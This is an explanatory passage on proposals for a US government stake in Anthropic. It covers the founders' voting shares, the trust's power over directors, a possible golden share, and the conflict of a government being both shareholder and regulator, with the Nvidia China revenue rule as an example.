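Even the 50% stake that Sanders proposed would not outvote the founders unless Congress also overrode Anthropic's charter. A government stake would gain weight in two situations. If the founders could not reach a majority among themselves, their Class F share would be voted in proportion to the Class A votes, so 10% of Class A would in effect be 10% of the total vote. And if the number of founders still at the company stayed below three for 90 days, the Class F share would disappear. The trust would still choose most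 of the board, and directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need longer to replace them.

The trust doesn't run Anthropic day to day. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can elect and remove directors but cannot itself dismiss Amodei, and thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The public's shares would carry none of these powers. A government shareholder also could not demand the weights, inspect an unreleased model or waive Anthropic's limits on military use. Its stake would be worth about $150 billion at the expected valuation, roughly seventeen times what the government paid for its Intel shares, but it would have less influence over management than Intel's largest shareholder could have if it chose to vote freely.

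A golden share would give officials much more control for much less money. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a special right to veto plant closures and some other decisions, without buying ordinary shares. A similar right at a frontier lab could cover a sale to a foreign buyer or the transfer of weights abroad. The Chinese government already uses small stakes with special rights in parts of Alibaba. Anthropic would have to amend its charter to create a golden share. That would take the agreement of its board and founders, or else an act of Congress and probably a lawsuit over compensation.

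A large stake might affect the government more than the company. Thubron reports that critics worry officials would be both shareholder and regulator. If the Treasury owned a tenth of a company worth $1.5 trillion, an order that cut its value by 5% would cost taxpayers $7.5 billion, and officials would know this when they decided whether to suspend a dangerous model. If they held shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, every order against Anthropic would look like an attempt to help their own investment. A version of this problem already exists with Nvidia. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that directs a share of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales in China to the US government, so the department that decides which chips are too dangerous to sell there now brings in money when it approves a sale.
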